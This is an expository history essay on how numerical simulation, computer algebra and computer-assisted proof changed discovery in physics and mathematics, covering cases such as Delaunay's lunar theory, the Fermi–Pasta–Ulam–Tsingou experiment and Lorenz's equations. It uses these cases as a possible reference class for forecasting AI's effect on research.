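# How past computational tools changed what physicists and mathematicians could discover

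## Calculation by hand, and two ways a tool can help

Physicists and mathematicians began using electronic computers in the 1940s and have since used them in three main ways. Numerical simulation computes step by step, in numbers, how a system described by equations behaves. Computer algebra manipulates formulas exactly, with symbols as well as numbers. In a computer-assisted proof, a program carries out some of the steps because there are too many to do by hand. It is fairly easy to show that these tools saved time, but harder to say how far they changed what people could discover at all. Their effect on discovery matters to anyone trying to forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to research.

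### Twenty years on the Moon

Before computers, the longest calculations in science came from astronomy. The Moon's path would be simple if only the Earth pulled on it, but the Sun pulls too, and no usable formula gives the general motion of three bodies attracting one another. The historian Olley recounts in *A task that exceeded the technology* that trying to account for the Moon's motion reputedly gave Newton headaches. His successors approximated the motion by starting with a simple orbit, then working out the largest correction, then the correction to that correction. They wrote the result as a long sum of sines and cosines, which astronomers called a "theory" of the Moon.

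A small case shows what the work was like. A planet circling the Sun, with nothing else pulling on it, obeys Kepler's equation:

E = u + e sin E

Here u is an angle that grows steadily with time, E is the angle that fixes where the planet is, and e, the eccentricity, measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. E stands on both sides, and no rearrangement with ordinary functions will free it. When e is small, though, E is close to u, so one can put u in place of E on the right and get a first approximation, u + e sin u. Putting that back into the right-hand side, expanding, and throwing away everything multiplied by e³ or a higher power gives a second:

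E ≈ u + e sin u + ½e² sin 2u

Each further round adds more terms, and a mistake in one round spoils the later ones. *Analytic calculations on digital computers for applications in physics and mathematics* (Gerdt, Tarasov and Shirkov, 1980) uses this equation to introduce the methods of celestial mechanics. The equation has one small quantity, whereas the Moon's motion has five that multiply one another in every combination: the eccentricities of two orbits, the tilt between them, the ratio of the Moon's distance to the Sun's, and the ratio of the month to the year.

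The French mathematician Charles-Eugène Delaunay began on this problem in 1846 and worked on it for twenty years, according to *Delaunay, Charles-Eugène* in the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers (2007). He aimed for the seventh order, which roughly means that he kept products of up to seven small factors. His two volumes, published in 1860 and 1867, filled 1,800 pages and contained about 40,000 equations. Delaunay kept every quantity as a letter until the end. A rival theory by the astronomer Peter Hansen put measured numbers in early, which shortened the derivation. But Olley explains that a better measurement then meant deriving the whole theory again, whereas Delaunay's readers could put the new value into the finished formula. Both theories were accurate to about one second of arc.

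Even a finished theory was slow to use. Nobody calculated a set of predictions from Delaunay's theory until 1911. With the theory that the astronomer E. W. Brown published in 1908, two people using his tables could calculate two lunar positions a day, just about fast enough to keep up with the Moon's motion.

Errors were a worse problem than slowness. When Delaunay's predictions disagreed with Hansen's tables, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier alleged that Delaunay's theory contained mistakes. Delaunay suggested in 1865 that the tides were slowing the Earth's rotation, which astronomers now believe is correct. No one else had worked through the thousands of terms in his theory, so it could be hard to tell a mistake from a new physical effect.

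### Three kinds of tool

Kepler's equation also shows the difference between calculating with numbers and calculating with formulas. With e = 0.1 and u = 1, repeating the earlier substitution in numbers gives E values of 1.0841, 1.0884 and 1.0886, after which the fourth decimal stops changing. The last value is a good answer for one orbit at one moment.

Numerical simulation uses this kind of arithmetic to follow a system through time. To simulate an orbit, a program takes the positions of the bodies, calculates their gravitational pulls on one another, moves them ahead by a short interval and repeats the process. According to Olley, astronomers mostly avoided the method before the twentieth century because it takes a great deal of arithmetic, does not easily reveal regularities such as the period of a repeated motion, and covers only the stretch of time calculated. Computers took over the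 arithmetic. In the late 1960s NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found the traditional lunar theory too inaccurate for guiding spacecraft and developed numerical integration instead. The American and British almanacs adopted numerical integration in 1984.

Computer algebra produces the formula itself. With the same values, u + e sin u + ½e² sin 2u comes to 1.0887, which is slightly off because the series stops at e². But the formula works for any small eccentricity at any time, and it shows how the answer depends on e. The software does algebra by operating on lists of numbers. In one scheme that Gerdt and colleagues describe, a program working with the variables x, y, z and w stores the term (54/7)x³yz² as the list 54, 7, 3, 1, 2, 0, which gives the fraction followed by the four powers. The coefficients stay exact even when the series is an approximation. In *Future Directions for Research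 in Symbolic Computation*, a report on a workshop of specialists, Boyle and Caviness (1990) describe computing the first terms of a series exactly and then putting in numbers as an important use of the software.

Physicists had an early computer algebra program, Schoonschip, by 1963. *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (Corless, Norman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first published use of another, REDUCE, replaced six months of human labour with fifteen minutes of computer time.

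In a computer-assisted proof, the computer helps in a different way, by checking cases. A theorem often covers infinitely many cases, but mathematicians can sometimes show that checking a finite number of them is enough. For example, to prove that no square number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, we only need to square the three possible remainders, 0, 1 and 2. The squares, 0, 1 and 4, leave remainders of 0, 1 and 1. Mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem, a statement about colouring maps, in 1976 by using a program to check far more cases than they could have checked by hand.

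A program can also check the reasoning in a proof, if someone first writes out every step in a logical language. The result is called a formal proof, and programs for writing and checking formal proofs, such as Lean, Coq (now Rocq) and HOL Light, are called proof assistants. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. Around 1956, Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon created the programming language IPL, and a major task for it was to show that a machine could check the proofs in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's derivation of mathematics from logic.

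### Delaunay's theory by machine

In 1958 astronomers were already discussing whether a computer could redo Delaunay's algebra. An informed estimate at the time was that the job would take 200 years of programmers' labour. Gerdt and colleagues report that by 1970 André Deprit, Jacques Henrard and Arnold Rom had done it in a year at Boeing's research laboratories in Seattle, using their own algebra program, MAO.

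Computer memory was the tightest constraint. Deprit (1996), in *L'algèbre symbolique en mécanique céleste*, recalls that even the largest and most expensive memories held no more than 256K, so the program had to merge similar terms as they appeared and erase intermediate results as soon as it could. One stage, which removed the terms that repeat within about a month, ran for twenty-eight hours without a break on an IBM 360-44.

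The three had chosen a newer method than Delaunay's, and they found at the end that they could not compare the two sets of formulas directly because the variables differed. They had to work out the equations linking the two sets of variables, then convert their own formulas to Delaunay's variables, since his formulas existed only in print.

Deprit, Henrard and Rom then compared the formulas term by term in *Analytical Lunar Ephemeris* (1971), up to the seventh order, or the fifth for the quantity that gives the Moon's distance.

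| Formula | Sine terms in Delaunay's list | Terms with an error | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude (position along the Sun's yearly path) | 460 | 38 | 49 |
| Latitude (position above or below that path) | 423 | 35 | 45 |
| Sine parallax (gives the distance) | not stated | 0 | 0 |
| Drift of the orbit's nearest point | none | – | 4 |
| Drift of the orbit's crossing points | none | – | 3 |

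That makes 101 corrections, which Deprit and colleagues call "relatively very few", since each sine term has its own long coefficient. Gerdt and colleagues say that the recomputation found only one error in the whole work, but the published corrections show that the final formulas contain more than one. The story most likely comes from a faulty addition that the Boeing group had found earlier in an intermediate expression, which may have caused several of the later mistakes.

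Delaunay's errors varied in size. In the drift of the crossing points, he had one numerator as 23 instead of 33 and another as 349 instead of 346½. In the drift of the nearest point, he had 25,291,729 where the machine gave 34,271,929. The group judged one important term in the longitude to be seriously wrong at the seventh order. Terms at that order are multiplied by many small factors, so a mistake in one changes the Moon's predicted position far less than the same mistake in an early term would. Deprit later wrote that Delaunay could be faulted only for small arithmetic slips made in haste.

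People had caught some of these slips by hand. Brown noticed two of them in 1897 but corrected only one properly. For the other, he proposed changing 73,423 to 73,413, but the right number was 72,873. The French astronomer Henri Andoyer published two of the longitude corrections in 1902. A year earlier, he had warned that most of the eighth- and ninth-order terms Delaunay added to the longitude were wrong, and the Boeing group's spot checks supported this. Beyond the seventh order, Delaunay had guessed by extrapolating from the terms already worked out.

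Delaunay's twenty years were about 6,000 times as long as the twenty-eight hours of machine time, but this compares all of one man's work with a single stage of the later project. That project took three people a year, or three person-years against Delaunay's twenty, a factor of about seven. This somewhat understates the gain, because the group also carried the theory further than Delaunay had. Still, seven is much closer to the gain an astronomer paying the salaries would have noticed. People still had to choose a method, write programs and convert variables. Such work is a bottleneck, meaning that the tool does not speed it up and it therefore limits the total gain.

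### Speed-up and enabling

A tool gives a *speed-up* when it helps people get a result sooner than they could by hand, but they could still have reached it by hand within a working lifetime. It is *enabling* when it lets them get a result they couldn't have reached by hand, or reveals something nobody was looking for. Boyle and Caviness similarly separate computations that people could do by hand, though less productively and less accurately, from those they could not. They then divide the second group into computations that are routine for a machine and those that are difficult even with one. Their scheme sorts calculations by difficulty, so it doesn't account for unexpected discoveries.

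Three questions help to decide which label a case deserves:

1. Could people have reached the result by hand within a working lifetime?
2. Did anyone seek it beforehand?
3. Did a proof or derivation without the computer follow later?

We can usually only guess whether someone could have reached a result by hand within a working lifetime. The best evidence that they could have is a later derivation by hand, though knowing the answer may have helped the person who found it. Asking whether anyone sought the result identifies discoveries that might have been possible by hand but that no one would have thought to attempt. The working lifetime is an arbitrary limit, and a large team of human calculators could extend it, at least where the work divides into independent pieces. Delaunay's calculation did not divide well, because each operation started from the result of the one before.

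For the seventh-order theory of the Moon, the tool clearly sped up existing work and made it more reliable. Delaunay had derived the theory by hand a century earlier, astronomers wanted it checked, and Brown and Andoyer had begun checking it with pen and paper.

The group went beyond Delaunay because they wanted the Moon's average distance to within ten metres, which in places took them to the twenty-first order. Delaunay was already guessing after the seventh, so it is hard to imagine anyone reaching the twenty-first by hand, and by the first question the computer was enabling here. Yet Deprit concedes that lunar theory gained little. When the group tried to add the effect of the Earth's flattened shape, the terms of the series shrank so slowly, and so many were needed, that they gave up. The three questions do not measure importance, so a computer can count as enabling even when the result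 matters little.

In 1959 the physicist B. Kent Harrison reported forty solutions, all of one particular form, to Einstein's equations for gravity in empty space. Gerdt and colleagues judged some of them too complicated for anyone to confirm by direct substitution without a computer. In 1972 researchers using two different algebra programs did the substitution independently, and four of the forty solutions failed. If Gerdt and colleagues are right about what was feasible by hand, the same kind of tool used in the previous example made this check possible.

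Speeding up calculation can also make new work possible. Olley observes that once a lunar theory no longer took a lifetime, a researcher could hope to try several approaches and carry each one through. A patient person might have completed any one of those theories by hand, but could not have completed several to compare.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting point. The cases judged comparable are called the reference class. Suppose a city wants to know whether its new metro line will open late. It can study its own construction schedule, or it can start with the share of earlier metro lines that opened late and adjust for local circumstances. That share will depend on whether the reference class includes all metro lines or only those that run under a river, and the city can't tell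 from the data which class is right.

Someone forecasting how much AI will speed up research has the same choice. AI's record is short, and many of its results are too new for anyone to know what will come of them. Simulation, computer algebra and computer-assisted proof have been in use for decades, long enough to see which results lasted, where the bottlenecks were and what people later managed without the machine. Their history also includes forecasts to learn from, such as the estimate of 200 programmer-years for Delaunay's theory. Informed people made that estimate looking only twelve years ahead, and it was too high by a factor of more than sixty.

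There are two reasons to be cautious about using these tools as a reference class for AI. First, histories tend to preserve the successes, so a base rate drawn from famous cases will probably be too high. Second, the older tools did a narrower job. Gerdt and colleagues wrote in 1980 that a computer can help with algebra only if a clearly defined procedure for finding the solution already exists. In the lunar work, people supplied that procedure every time. The more often an AI system finds the procedure itself, the less we can learn about it from the older cases.

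## 1945–1965: the first experiments run on computers

In the twenty years after 1945, some researchers used computers much as a physicist uses a laboratory. They wrote down simple equations, had a machine calculate thousands of steps, and looked at what came out. Deprit, Henrard and Rom knew what kind of answer they would get when they redid the theory of the Moon, but several of these experiments surprised the people who set them up.

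### The Monte Carlo method

In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness, and he wondered how often a game of Canfield ends in a win. Eckhardt (1987) recounts that Ulam spent a lot of time trying to calculate the answer with combinatorics, then asked whether it would be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins.

The Monte Carlo method is a general version of this idea:

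1. Describe a process in which chance decides what happens at each stage.
2. Use random numbers to play the process out once, and record the result.
3. Repeat this many times and take the average.

The estimate improves slowly as the number of deals grows. If one deal in ten comes out successfully, an estimate from a hundred deals will typically be off by about three percentage points, and one from ten thousand deals by about 0.3. Each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many deals, which makes the method tedious by hand and attractive on a machine.

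Ulam worked with the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed nuclear weapons and had a problem of this kind. A neutron in a bomb travels a random distance before hitting a nucleus, which may deflect it, absorb it, or split and release more neutrons. John von Neumann, the mathematician behind much of early computer design, explained in a letter to Robert Richtmyer how a computer could solve such problems by sampling. Eckhardt calls the letter the first plan of a Monte Carlo calculation for an electronic computer. The underlying statistics were older, and Metropolis (1987) describes a rebirth of statistical sampling. The Nuclear Museum says Enrico Fermi had probably used the method at Los Alamos during the war.

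Los Alamos also needed computers because many of its equations were nonlinear. In a linear equation, doubling the cause doubles the effect, and physicists can split a complicated motion into simple ones, solve each, and add the solutions. Nonlinear equations can't be solved this way. Metropolis recalled that theorists before the war had "a built-in shyness" about them. The laboratory's own computer, MANIAC, first ran in March 1952. It had five kilobytes of memory and did thousands of calculations a second.

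In 1953 Metropolis, Arianna and Marshall Rosenbluth, and Augusta and Edward Teller used the MANIAC computer to calculate the pressure of a two-dimensional fluid of rigid particles. Their program picked a particle and proposed a small random move. If the move would make two particles overlap, the particle stayed put; otherwise it moved. Either way, the program recorded the arrangement before proposing another move. For particles that also attract or repel one another, the program makes any move that lowers the energy. If a move would raise the energy by ΔE, the program makes it with probability e^(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Averages over the recorded arrangements give the material's properties. Lepri, Livi and Ruffo (2023), in *1953*, report that the Metropolis paper has nearly 50,000 citations and that none of its five authors used the algorithm again.

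Ulam could have dealt a hundred hands of solitaire himself, so a computer would only have answered his original question faster. But even a small sample of a fluid has far too many possible arrangements for anyone to list, and a useful average needs a very large number of moves.

### The Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou experiment

Fermi, Ulam and the physicist John Pasta planned another use of MANIAC in the summer of 1952. In a passage that Chazottes and Monticelli (2022), in *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics*, quote, Ulam recalled that they wanted a problem that was simple to state but needed more calculation than pencil and paper or mechanical calculators could manage. They chose a vibrating string, which they represented as a row of equal masses joined by springs, with both ends fixed. In the main version, each mass obeys

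xᵢ″ = (xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ) + α[(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² − (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)²]

Here xᵢ is the displacement of the i-th mass, and xᵢ″ is its acceleration. The first bracket describes ordinary springs, which pull in proportion to how far they stretch. The second adds a small force that depends on the square of the stretch, which makes the equation nonlinear. The group chose α so that this extra force was at most about a tenth of the ordinary one. They used up to 64 masses, and 32 in the best-known run.

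Without the extra force, the chain vibrates like an ideal guitar string. Any motion is a mixture of fixed patterns called modes, with a single arch in mode 1, two half-waves in mode 2, and so on. Each mode keeps its own energy unless the extra force is present, which lets the modes exchange energy. The group started the chain in mode 1 and expected the energy to spread until every mode had, on average, an equal share, much as heat spreads through a solid. They wanted to measure how long that would take.

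Mary Tsingou wrote the program and ran it in the summer of 1953. The program followed the chain in short time steps, called cycles, and calculated the energy in each mode every few hundred cycles. The group checked that the total energy stayed constant. They also ran the chain without the extra force, and it behaved correctly to within about one per cent after 10,000 cycles. The cover of the 1955 report lists Tsingou among those who did the work, but not among those who wrote the report. Dauxois (2008), in *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and a mysterious lady*, argued for adding her name to the experiment, and many physicists now include it.

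At first the energy moved as expected, into mode 2, then mode 3, and so on. *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I* (Fermi, Pasta and Ulam, 1955) reports that the spreading then stopped, and only the first few modes exchanged energy with one another. At one point mode 2 held more energy than all the others together, and later mode 3 held the most. Finally mode 1 returned to within one per cent of its starting energy. The run with 32 masses lasted about 30,000 cycles, or roughly 160 swings of the string.

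Some physicists suspected that the machine had not run for long enough. Tsingou and a colleague, James Tuck, made much longer runs in 1961 and published them in 1972. *Dispersive Fractalization in Linear and Nonlinear Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou Lattices* (2020) describes how the returns to the starting state in these runs became less exact for a while, then much more exact again. Later theory partly supports the sceptics. Lepri and colleagues explain that, at low energy, the chain behaves for a very long time almost exactly like another chain, which Morikazu Toda solved in 1967 and in which energy never spreads evenly. Small differences between the two chains can eventually cause the energy to spread evenly, as Fermi expected, but this takes far longer than MANIAC could simulate. If the energy is low enough for the number of masses, it never spreads evenly.

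### Solitons, and the theory that followed

Martin Kruskal and Norman Zabusky took up the puzzle in the early 1960s. They found that long waves in such a chain approximately obey an equation that Diederik Korteweg and Gustav de Vries had published in 1895 to explain a solitary wave seen in a canal:

uₜ + u·uₓ + δ²·uₓₓₓ = 0

Here u is the height of the wave, and the subscripts stand for rates of change in time (t) and along the wave (x). The second term makes high parts of the wave travel faster than low parts, so the front grows steeper. The third term, whose size depends on δ, is large only where the wave changes over a short distance, and it stops the front from becoming vertical.

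In *Interaction of "Solitons" in a Collisionless Plasma* (1965), Zabusky and Kruskal solved the equation numerically, starting from one smooth wave on a closed loop. The wave steepened, then broke into a train of eight narrow pulses. Taller pulses moved faster and caught up with shorter ones. The pulses came out of each collision with almost the same size and shape, even though colliding pulses in a nonlinear system might be expected to break each other up. Zabusky and Kruskal called these pulses solitons.

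Solitons explained the near return. Each soliton circles the loop at its own speed, and after about thirty times as long as the first wave took to steepen, nearly all of them came into step and almost rebuilt the starting wave. Later returns are less exact because the solitons arrive increasingly out of step, until their timing improves again. This cycle also explains the pattern in Tuck and Tsingou's longer runs.

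In 1967, fourteen years after Tsingou's runs and two years after the discovery of solitons, Gardner, Greene, Kruskal and Robert Miura found a way to solve the Korteweg–de Vries equation exactly for any starting wave that flattens out quickly enough on both sides. Their method predicts exactly which solitons will emerge. Proofs about the chain itself took longer. In 1971 Takaaki Nishida proved a first result for a version with cubed stretches, but only for certain numbers of masses. Mathematicians did not extend it to all lengths of that chain until 2006.

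Nobody had been looking for the near return, and the group had expected the opposite, so the computer was enabling by the definition used here. The exact solution of 1967 suggests that solitons could have been found by hand, but in the seventy years after the equation was published in 1895, no one had found out what happens when its solitary waves collide.

### Hard spheres that freeze

Attraction between molecules helps hold an ordinary solid together. In the 1950s physicists disagreed about whether hard spheres, which only bounce off one another, could also freeze. John Kirkwood had predicted from an approximate theory that they would, but many theorists doubted it. When George Uhlenbeck put the question to a vote at a 1957 conference, the panel split evenly.

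That year Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright, at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, published a simulation of 32 spheres, or 108 in other runs, in a box. The spheres started in an orderly crystal pattern, moving in random directions. A sphere that left through one side re-entered through the opposite side, so the box had no walls. Between collisions the spheres moved in straight lines, so the program worked out which two would collide next, moved every sphere ahead to that moment, changed the velocities of those two, and repeated. Alder and Wainwright calculated the pressure from the momentum the spheres exchanged.

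At medium densities, the pressure stayed near one of two levels and occasionally jumped between them. At the lower level each sphere remained trapped among its neighbours, as in a solid, while at the higher level the spheres changed places, as in a fluid. William Wood and J. D. Jacobson at Los Alamos found the same two levels with the Monte Carlo method, in a paper published alongside. With only thirty-two spheres, the sudden jumps were strong evidence for freezing but not proof. In the 1980s experimenters saw tiny plastic spheres suspended in a liquid crystallize at about the density found in simulations.

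People had asked this question before the computer answered it, unlike the one that arose from the string experiment. No one settled it by hand derivation, either beforehand or in the decades that followed, but people did explain the answer. At high density, a sphere has more room to move in an orderly pattern than in a disorderly heap, so order allows more possible arrangements.

### Lorenz's convection equations

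Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that linear statistical methods could forecast the weather well. To test them, he wanted a simple set of equations whose solutions never repeat. In 1961, while working with an early weather model, he restarted a run from the middle by typing in numbers from a printout, which gave three digits where the machine had been using six. The new run followed the old one for a while and then diverged. According to *The coyote who found chaos* (2026), Lorenz ran it again, got the same result, and later said, "I became rather excited."

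Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, used a smaller system, a simplified model of a fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top:

X′ = −10X + 10Y
Y′ = −XZ + 28X − Y
Z′ = XY − (8/3)Z

X measures how strongly the fluid circulates, Y the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z how far the temperature departs from an even change with height. The primes stand for rates of change. Each step took about a second on the Royal McBee LGP-30, a small office computer, so the 6,000 steps that Lorenz reports took well under two hours, not counting printing. At first the circulation swung above and below a steady rate, by a little more each time. After about step 1,650 it began to reverse direction at irregular intervals.

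Lorenz then noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost exactly determined the height of the next. He reduced the pattern to a simple rule for a number M between 0 and 1, which doubles M if it is below ½ and replaces it with 2 − 2M if it is above ½. After eight rounds, a starting value of 0.200 becomes 0.800, while 0.201 becomes 0.544. The gap doubles each round, so the initial difference of 0.001 grows to 0.256. No one can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and Lorenz concluded that detailed forecasts for the distant future may well be impossible.

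Lorenz made much of his argument without a computer. He proved that a solution which stays within bounds, keeps coming close to its earlier states and never settles into repetition must be unstable, so that some states very near it end up far away. Henri Poincaré had already remarked in 1908 that small initial differences can produce very large ones later. But Lorenz pointed out that his theorem would matter only if such solutions existed, and that numerical calculation was probably the easiest way to find one. The computer gave him an example with just three equations. According to Chazottes and Monticelli, physicists and mathematicians took almost ten years to see its importance. Only in 1998 did Warwick Tucker prove that the structure Lorenz's solutions trace out really exists.

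Lorenz was looking for solutions that never repeat, and he found them. The effect he discovered by accident when he restarted a run became the more important result.

A strange result could also come from a faulty program or from rounding errors. In 1962 the astronomer Michel Hénon studied a simplified model of a star moving through a galaxy and saw orderly orbits mixed with irregular ones. To check this, he asked a graduate student, Carl Heiles, to write the program independently and run it on a different computer. They also repeated the work with other numerical methods before publishing in 1964.

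### Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer's conjecture

Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used the EDSAC computers at Cambridge to study elliptic curves, a topic in pure mathematics. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, apart from a few degenerate cases. Number theorists want to find its rational solutions, in which x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. A geometric rule produces new rational solutions from old ones. The rank r of the curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, leaving aside a finite set of special ones. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many rational solutions.

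No one knew a method guaranteed to find the rank of every curve. It is much easier to count solutions "modulo p", which means keeping only the remainders after dividing by a prime number p. Take y² = x³ − x and p = 5. For x = 0, 1 and 4, the right-hand side leaves remainder 0, so y must be 0. For x = 2 it leaves 1, so y can be 1 or 4. For x = 3 it leaves 4, so y can be 2 or 3. This makes seven solutions. Mathematicians add one "point at infinity", so the total, written N₅, is 8.

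Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer wondered whether a curve with many rational solutions would also tend to have many solutions modulo p. They divided each N_p by p and multiplied these fractions together for all primes up to some limit P. As Birch, Colliot-Thélène and colleagues, in *In lieu of Birthday Greetings*, describe, they did this for curves with a between −20 and 20 and b between −30 and 30, about 2,500 equations in all. The product grew roughly as

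C · (log P)^r

where C is a constant that differs from curve to curve. On suitable logarithmic scales, the points for one curve lie near a straight line whose slope is the rank. A published plot has five such lines, for curves of the form y² = x³ − dx with d = 1, 5, 34, 1,254 and 29,274, and their slopes are close to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had low priority on the machine, but on certain nights they could use it from midnight until it broke down, usually after a couple of hours. In *Peter Swinnerton-Dyer (1927–2018)*, by Birch, Coates and colleagues, Birch recalls that the match was good enough to convince the two of them, but no one else. The products fluctuated too much for them to guess a formula for C. Colleagues pushed them towards the function L(E, s), which combines the counts for all primes. Their conjecture then took its present form: the order of the function's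 zero at s = 1 (how flat the function is there) equals the rank. If the rank is 0, the function is not zero there. They checked the conjecture for roughly a thousand curves.

Mathematicians later proved the statement for curves where the order of the zero is at most one. The general conjecture was still open in early September 2026. It was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, by the count in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

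Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer were looking for a link of this general kind because mathematicians had found one for simpler equations. They worked out the form of the new link from their computed results. Coates stresses that nineteenth-century mathematicians knew formulas for L(E, 1) on some of these curves but saw no connection to rational solutions.

### Could patient people have found the same patterns?

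These experiments were arguably only arithmetic, and there is some evidence that a patient person with a desk calculator could have found the same patterns. In 1952 Alan Turing published a theory of how chemicals that react and spread could form an animal's spots, and he did most of the calculations by hand, including those behind a drawing of a dappled pattern. Carl Friedrich Gauss, working without a computer, found the approximate law for how prime numbers thin out long before anyone proved it. *AI Mathematician* (He, 2026) discusses Gauss's discovery alongside the work on EDSAC.

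A rough count helps assess the reply. It assumes that a person takes ten seconds to do one addition, multiplication or similar operation and write down the result, and works 2,000 hours a year without making mistakes.

| Calculation | Operations | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz: 6,000 steps | 216,000 | 4 months |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer: five curves, primes below 1,000 | 1.9 million | 2½ years |
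| Alder and Wainwright: 32 spheres, 7,000 collisions (an hour on an IBM 704) | 9 million | 12 years |
| Fermi and colleagues: 32 masses, 30,000 cycles | 10 million | 13 years |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer: 2,500 curves, primes below 1,000 | at least 190 million | at least 260 years |

The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the limit of 1,000 for the primes is only an example. Even so, the reply is plainly right about Lorenz and about the five curves, where known shortcuts would have reduced the work further. It may also be right about the string. Ulam thought the problem was beyond pencil and paper, but 32 people, each calculating the motion of one mass, could have finished the main run in about five months. The large table of curves was too much for one person, though a big team could have divided it. Alder and Wainwright's work is the hardest to imagine doing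 by hand, because it took many hours of machine time and each collision depended on the one before.

The reply is weaker at explaining why anyone would have started such a calculation by hand. Fermi's group thought they knew how the string would behave and wanted only the rate. Few laboratories would have paid 32 people for five months to measure that, and then paid them again to try cubed stretches or a different starting shape. Those further runs showed the group that the near return was not peculiar to one case. The mathematician Oscar Lanford made a similar point about the later discovery that many simple repeated formulas become chaotic in the same pattern. The methods were elementary, he said, and people could have developed the theory long before "if anyone had suspected that there was anything worth studying." Judged by arithmetic alone, Lorenz's run and perhaps the main run of the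 string were speed-ups. They were enabling because an inexpensive calculation revealed something that no one had a reason to pay people to look for.

People remember these experiments, but others led to less. In the early 1960s Ulam and Paul Stein applied simple cubic formulas repeatedly on one of the fastest computers of the day and photographed the patterns on a screen. A reviewer for *Mathematical Reviews* granted that computers might give mathematicians insight, but found no firm new results of general interest in their paper and "only slight traces of any digestion" of the output. Nobody has counted how many computer experiments of those years produced similarly little.

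## 1962–1973: computer algebra and the test of quantum electrodynamics

Fermi's group used a computer because they had no formula for how their string would move. Particle physicists in the early 1960s had formulas and clear rules for working them out, but a single calculation could take months and still come out wrong. A few of them wrote programs to do the algebra, at first for their own use. Within ten years, physicists had used these programs to correct a published prediction about hydrogen and to extend one about the electron beyond what anyone had calculated by hand.

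### Diagrams, loops and traces

Quantum electrodynamics (QED) is the theory of how electrons and light affect each other. One of its sharpest tests is the electron's strength as a magnet, which physicists express as a number g. The simplest calculation gives g = 2. The real value is slightly larger, because the electron can emit and reabsorb particles of light (photons), and physicists write the excess as a series:

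(g − 2)/2 = A₁(α/π) + A₂(α/π)² + A₃(α/π)³ + …

Here α, the fine-structure constant, measures the strength of the electric force. It is about 1/137, so α/π is about 1/430, and each term is usually hundreds of times smaller than the one before. In 1948 Julian Schwinger found that A₁ = ½, which makes the excess about 0.00116.

Calculating the later coefficients takes far more work, which physicists organize with Feynman diagrams, devised by Richard Feynman in the late 1940s. Each diagram stands for one term in the calculation. Solid lines represent electrons and wavy lines represent photons, and fixed rules turn every line and every meeting point into a factor in a formula. When an electron emits a photon and later reabsorbs it, the lines enclose a loop. The momentum around the loop can take any value, so the physicist has to use an integral to add up the contributions from all possible values.

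A₁ comes from diagrams with one loop, A₂ from diagrams with two, and so on. *The development of computational methods for Feynman diagrams* (Harlander and Martinez, 2024) lists 1 diagram with one loop, 7 with two, 72 with three and 891 with four.

Each diagram also gets harder. The rules attach a Dirac matrix, a four-by-four table of numbers, to each electron line and each meeting point. The physicist has to multiply these matrices together and find the trace of the product, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. A standard formula does this by pairing the matrices off. Two matrices allow one pairing, and four matrices a, b, c and d allow three:

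trace(abcd) = 4[(a·b)(c·d) − (a·c)(b·d) + (a·d)(b·c)]

With twelve matrices, the first can pair with any of the 11 others. That leaves ten, and the first of those can pair with any of 9. Continuing in this way gives

11 × 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 10,395 terms.

Someone writing down a term every ten seconds would need 29 hours to write out this one trace, before simplifying it. Most of the terms combine or cancel, and the final formula is often short, but an error in any one term can make the formula wrong.

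### Schoonschip, REDUCE and ASHMEDAI

At a conference in Poland in 1962, Feynman described getting stuck on a diagram in a quantum theory of gravity until John Matthews did the algebra on a computer. Feynman thought it was probably the first algebra problem that only a machine had done. Matthews's program did not spread, but three others from about the same time did.

Wolfram (2021), in *Tini Veltman (1931–2021)*, traces all three programs to one conversation on the cafeteria terrace at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. This account is probably too simple, because Remiddi (2021), in *Schoonschip, the Largest Time Equation and the Continuous Dimensional Regularisation*, dates the first version of one of the programs to 1961, before the conversation.

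Martinus Veltman, a Dutch physicist, wanted to know how photons interact with a then hypothetical charged particle that carries the weak nuclear force. T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang had worked on an early version of the problem with a computer, but according to Wolfram they apparently would not share the programs. The full calculation grew to about 50,000 terms before it shrank again. While visiting the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California, Veltman wrote a program called Schoonschip to handle it. Veltman and Williams report in *Schoonschip '91* that the program first ran in December 1963 and solved the problem.

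A Schoonschip user typed in a formula and a list of substitutions. The program applied the substitutions to every term, took the traces, collected matching terms and printed the result. It had no built-in rules of calculus, so users supplied any they needed. To save time and memory, Veltman wrote it in assembly language, the elementary instructions of one particular type of computer. The program stored fractions as decimals, because the machine handled decimals fastest, and converted them back to fractions at the end, so that 0.142857142857… became 1/7. Remiddi explains that it used the first twenty digits to find a candidate fraction and the remaining digits to check it.

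Anthony Hearn, an Australian at Stanford, wrote REDUCE in LISP, a language for processing lists of symbols. John McCarthy, who created LISP, encouraged him to use it and arranged computer time. REDUCE began as a program for calculating traces and grew into a general system that could also differentiate, simplify fractions and work with matrices. It could write its answers as code in FORTRAN, the usual language for numerical work, so physicists could use them directly in numerical calculations.

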